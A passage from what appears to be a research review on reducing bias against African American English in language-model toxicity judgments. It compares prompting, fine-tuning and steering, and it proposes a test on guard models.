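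This reduced the bias in Llama 3.1 8B on some traits when the model rated tweets one at a time, but the improvement wasn't consistent when the model compared tweets side by side. It is also unclear which traits improved, because the paper gives two different lists of five and only "sophistication" is on both. The alternative, a prompt telling the model to avoid bias, helped in most cases, but its effect varied with the wording and from run to run.

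None of these studies relabels toxicity data for a large language model, compares the result with steering or editing, and counts the harmless AAE posts that each version flags. A guard model would suit this test, because developers train guard models on text labelled safe or harmful. A general-purpose model that judges posts from a prompt may never have trained on such labels, so a team would first have to fine-tune it on corrected examples. A team that rents a closed model can't edit or steer it, but can change the prompt and may be able to fine-tune it.
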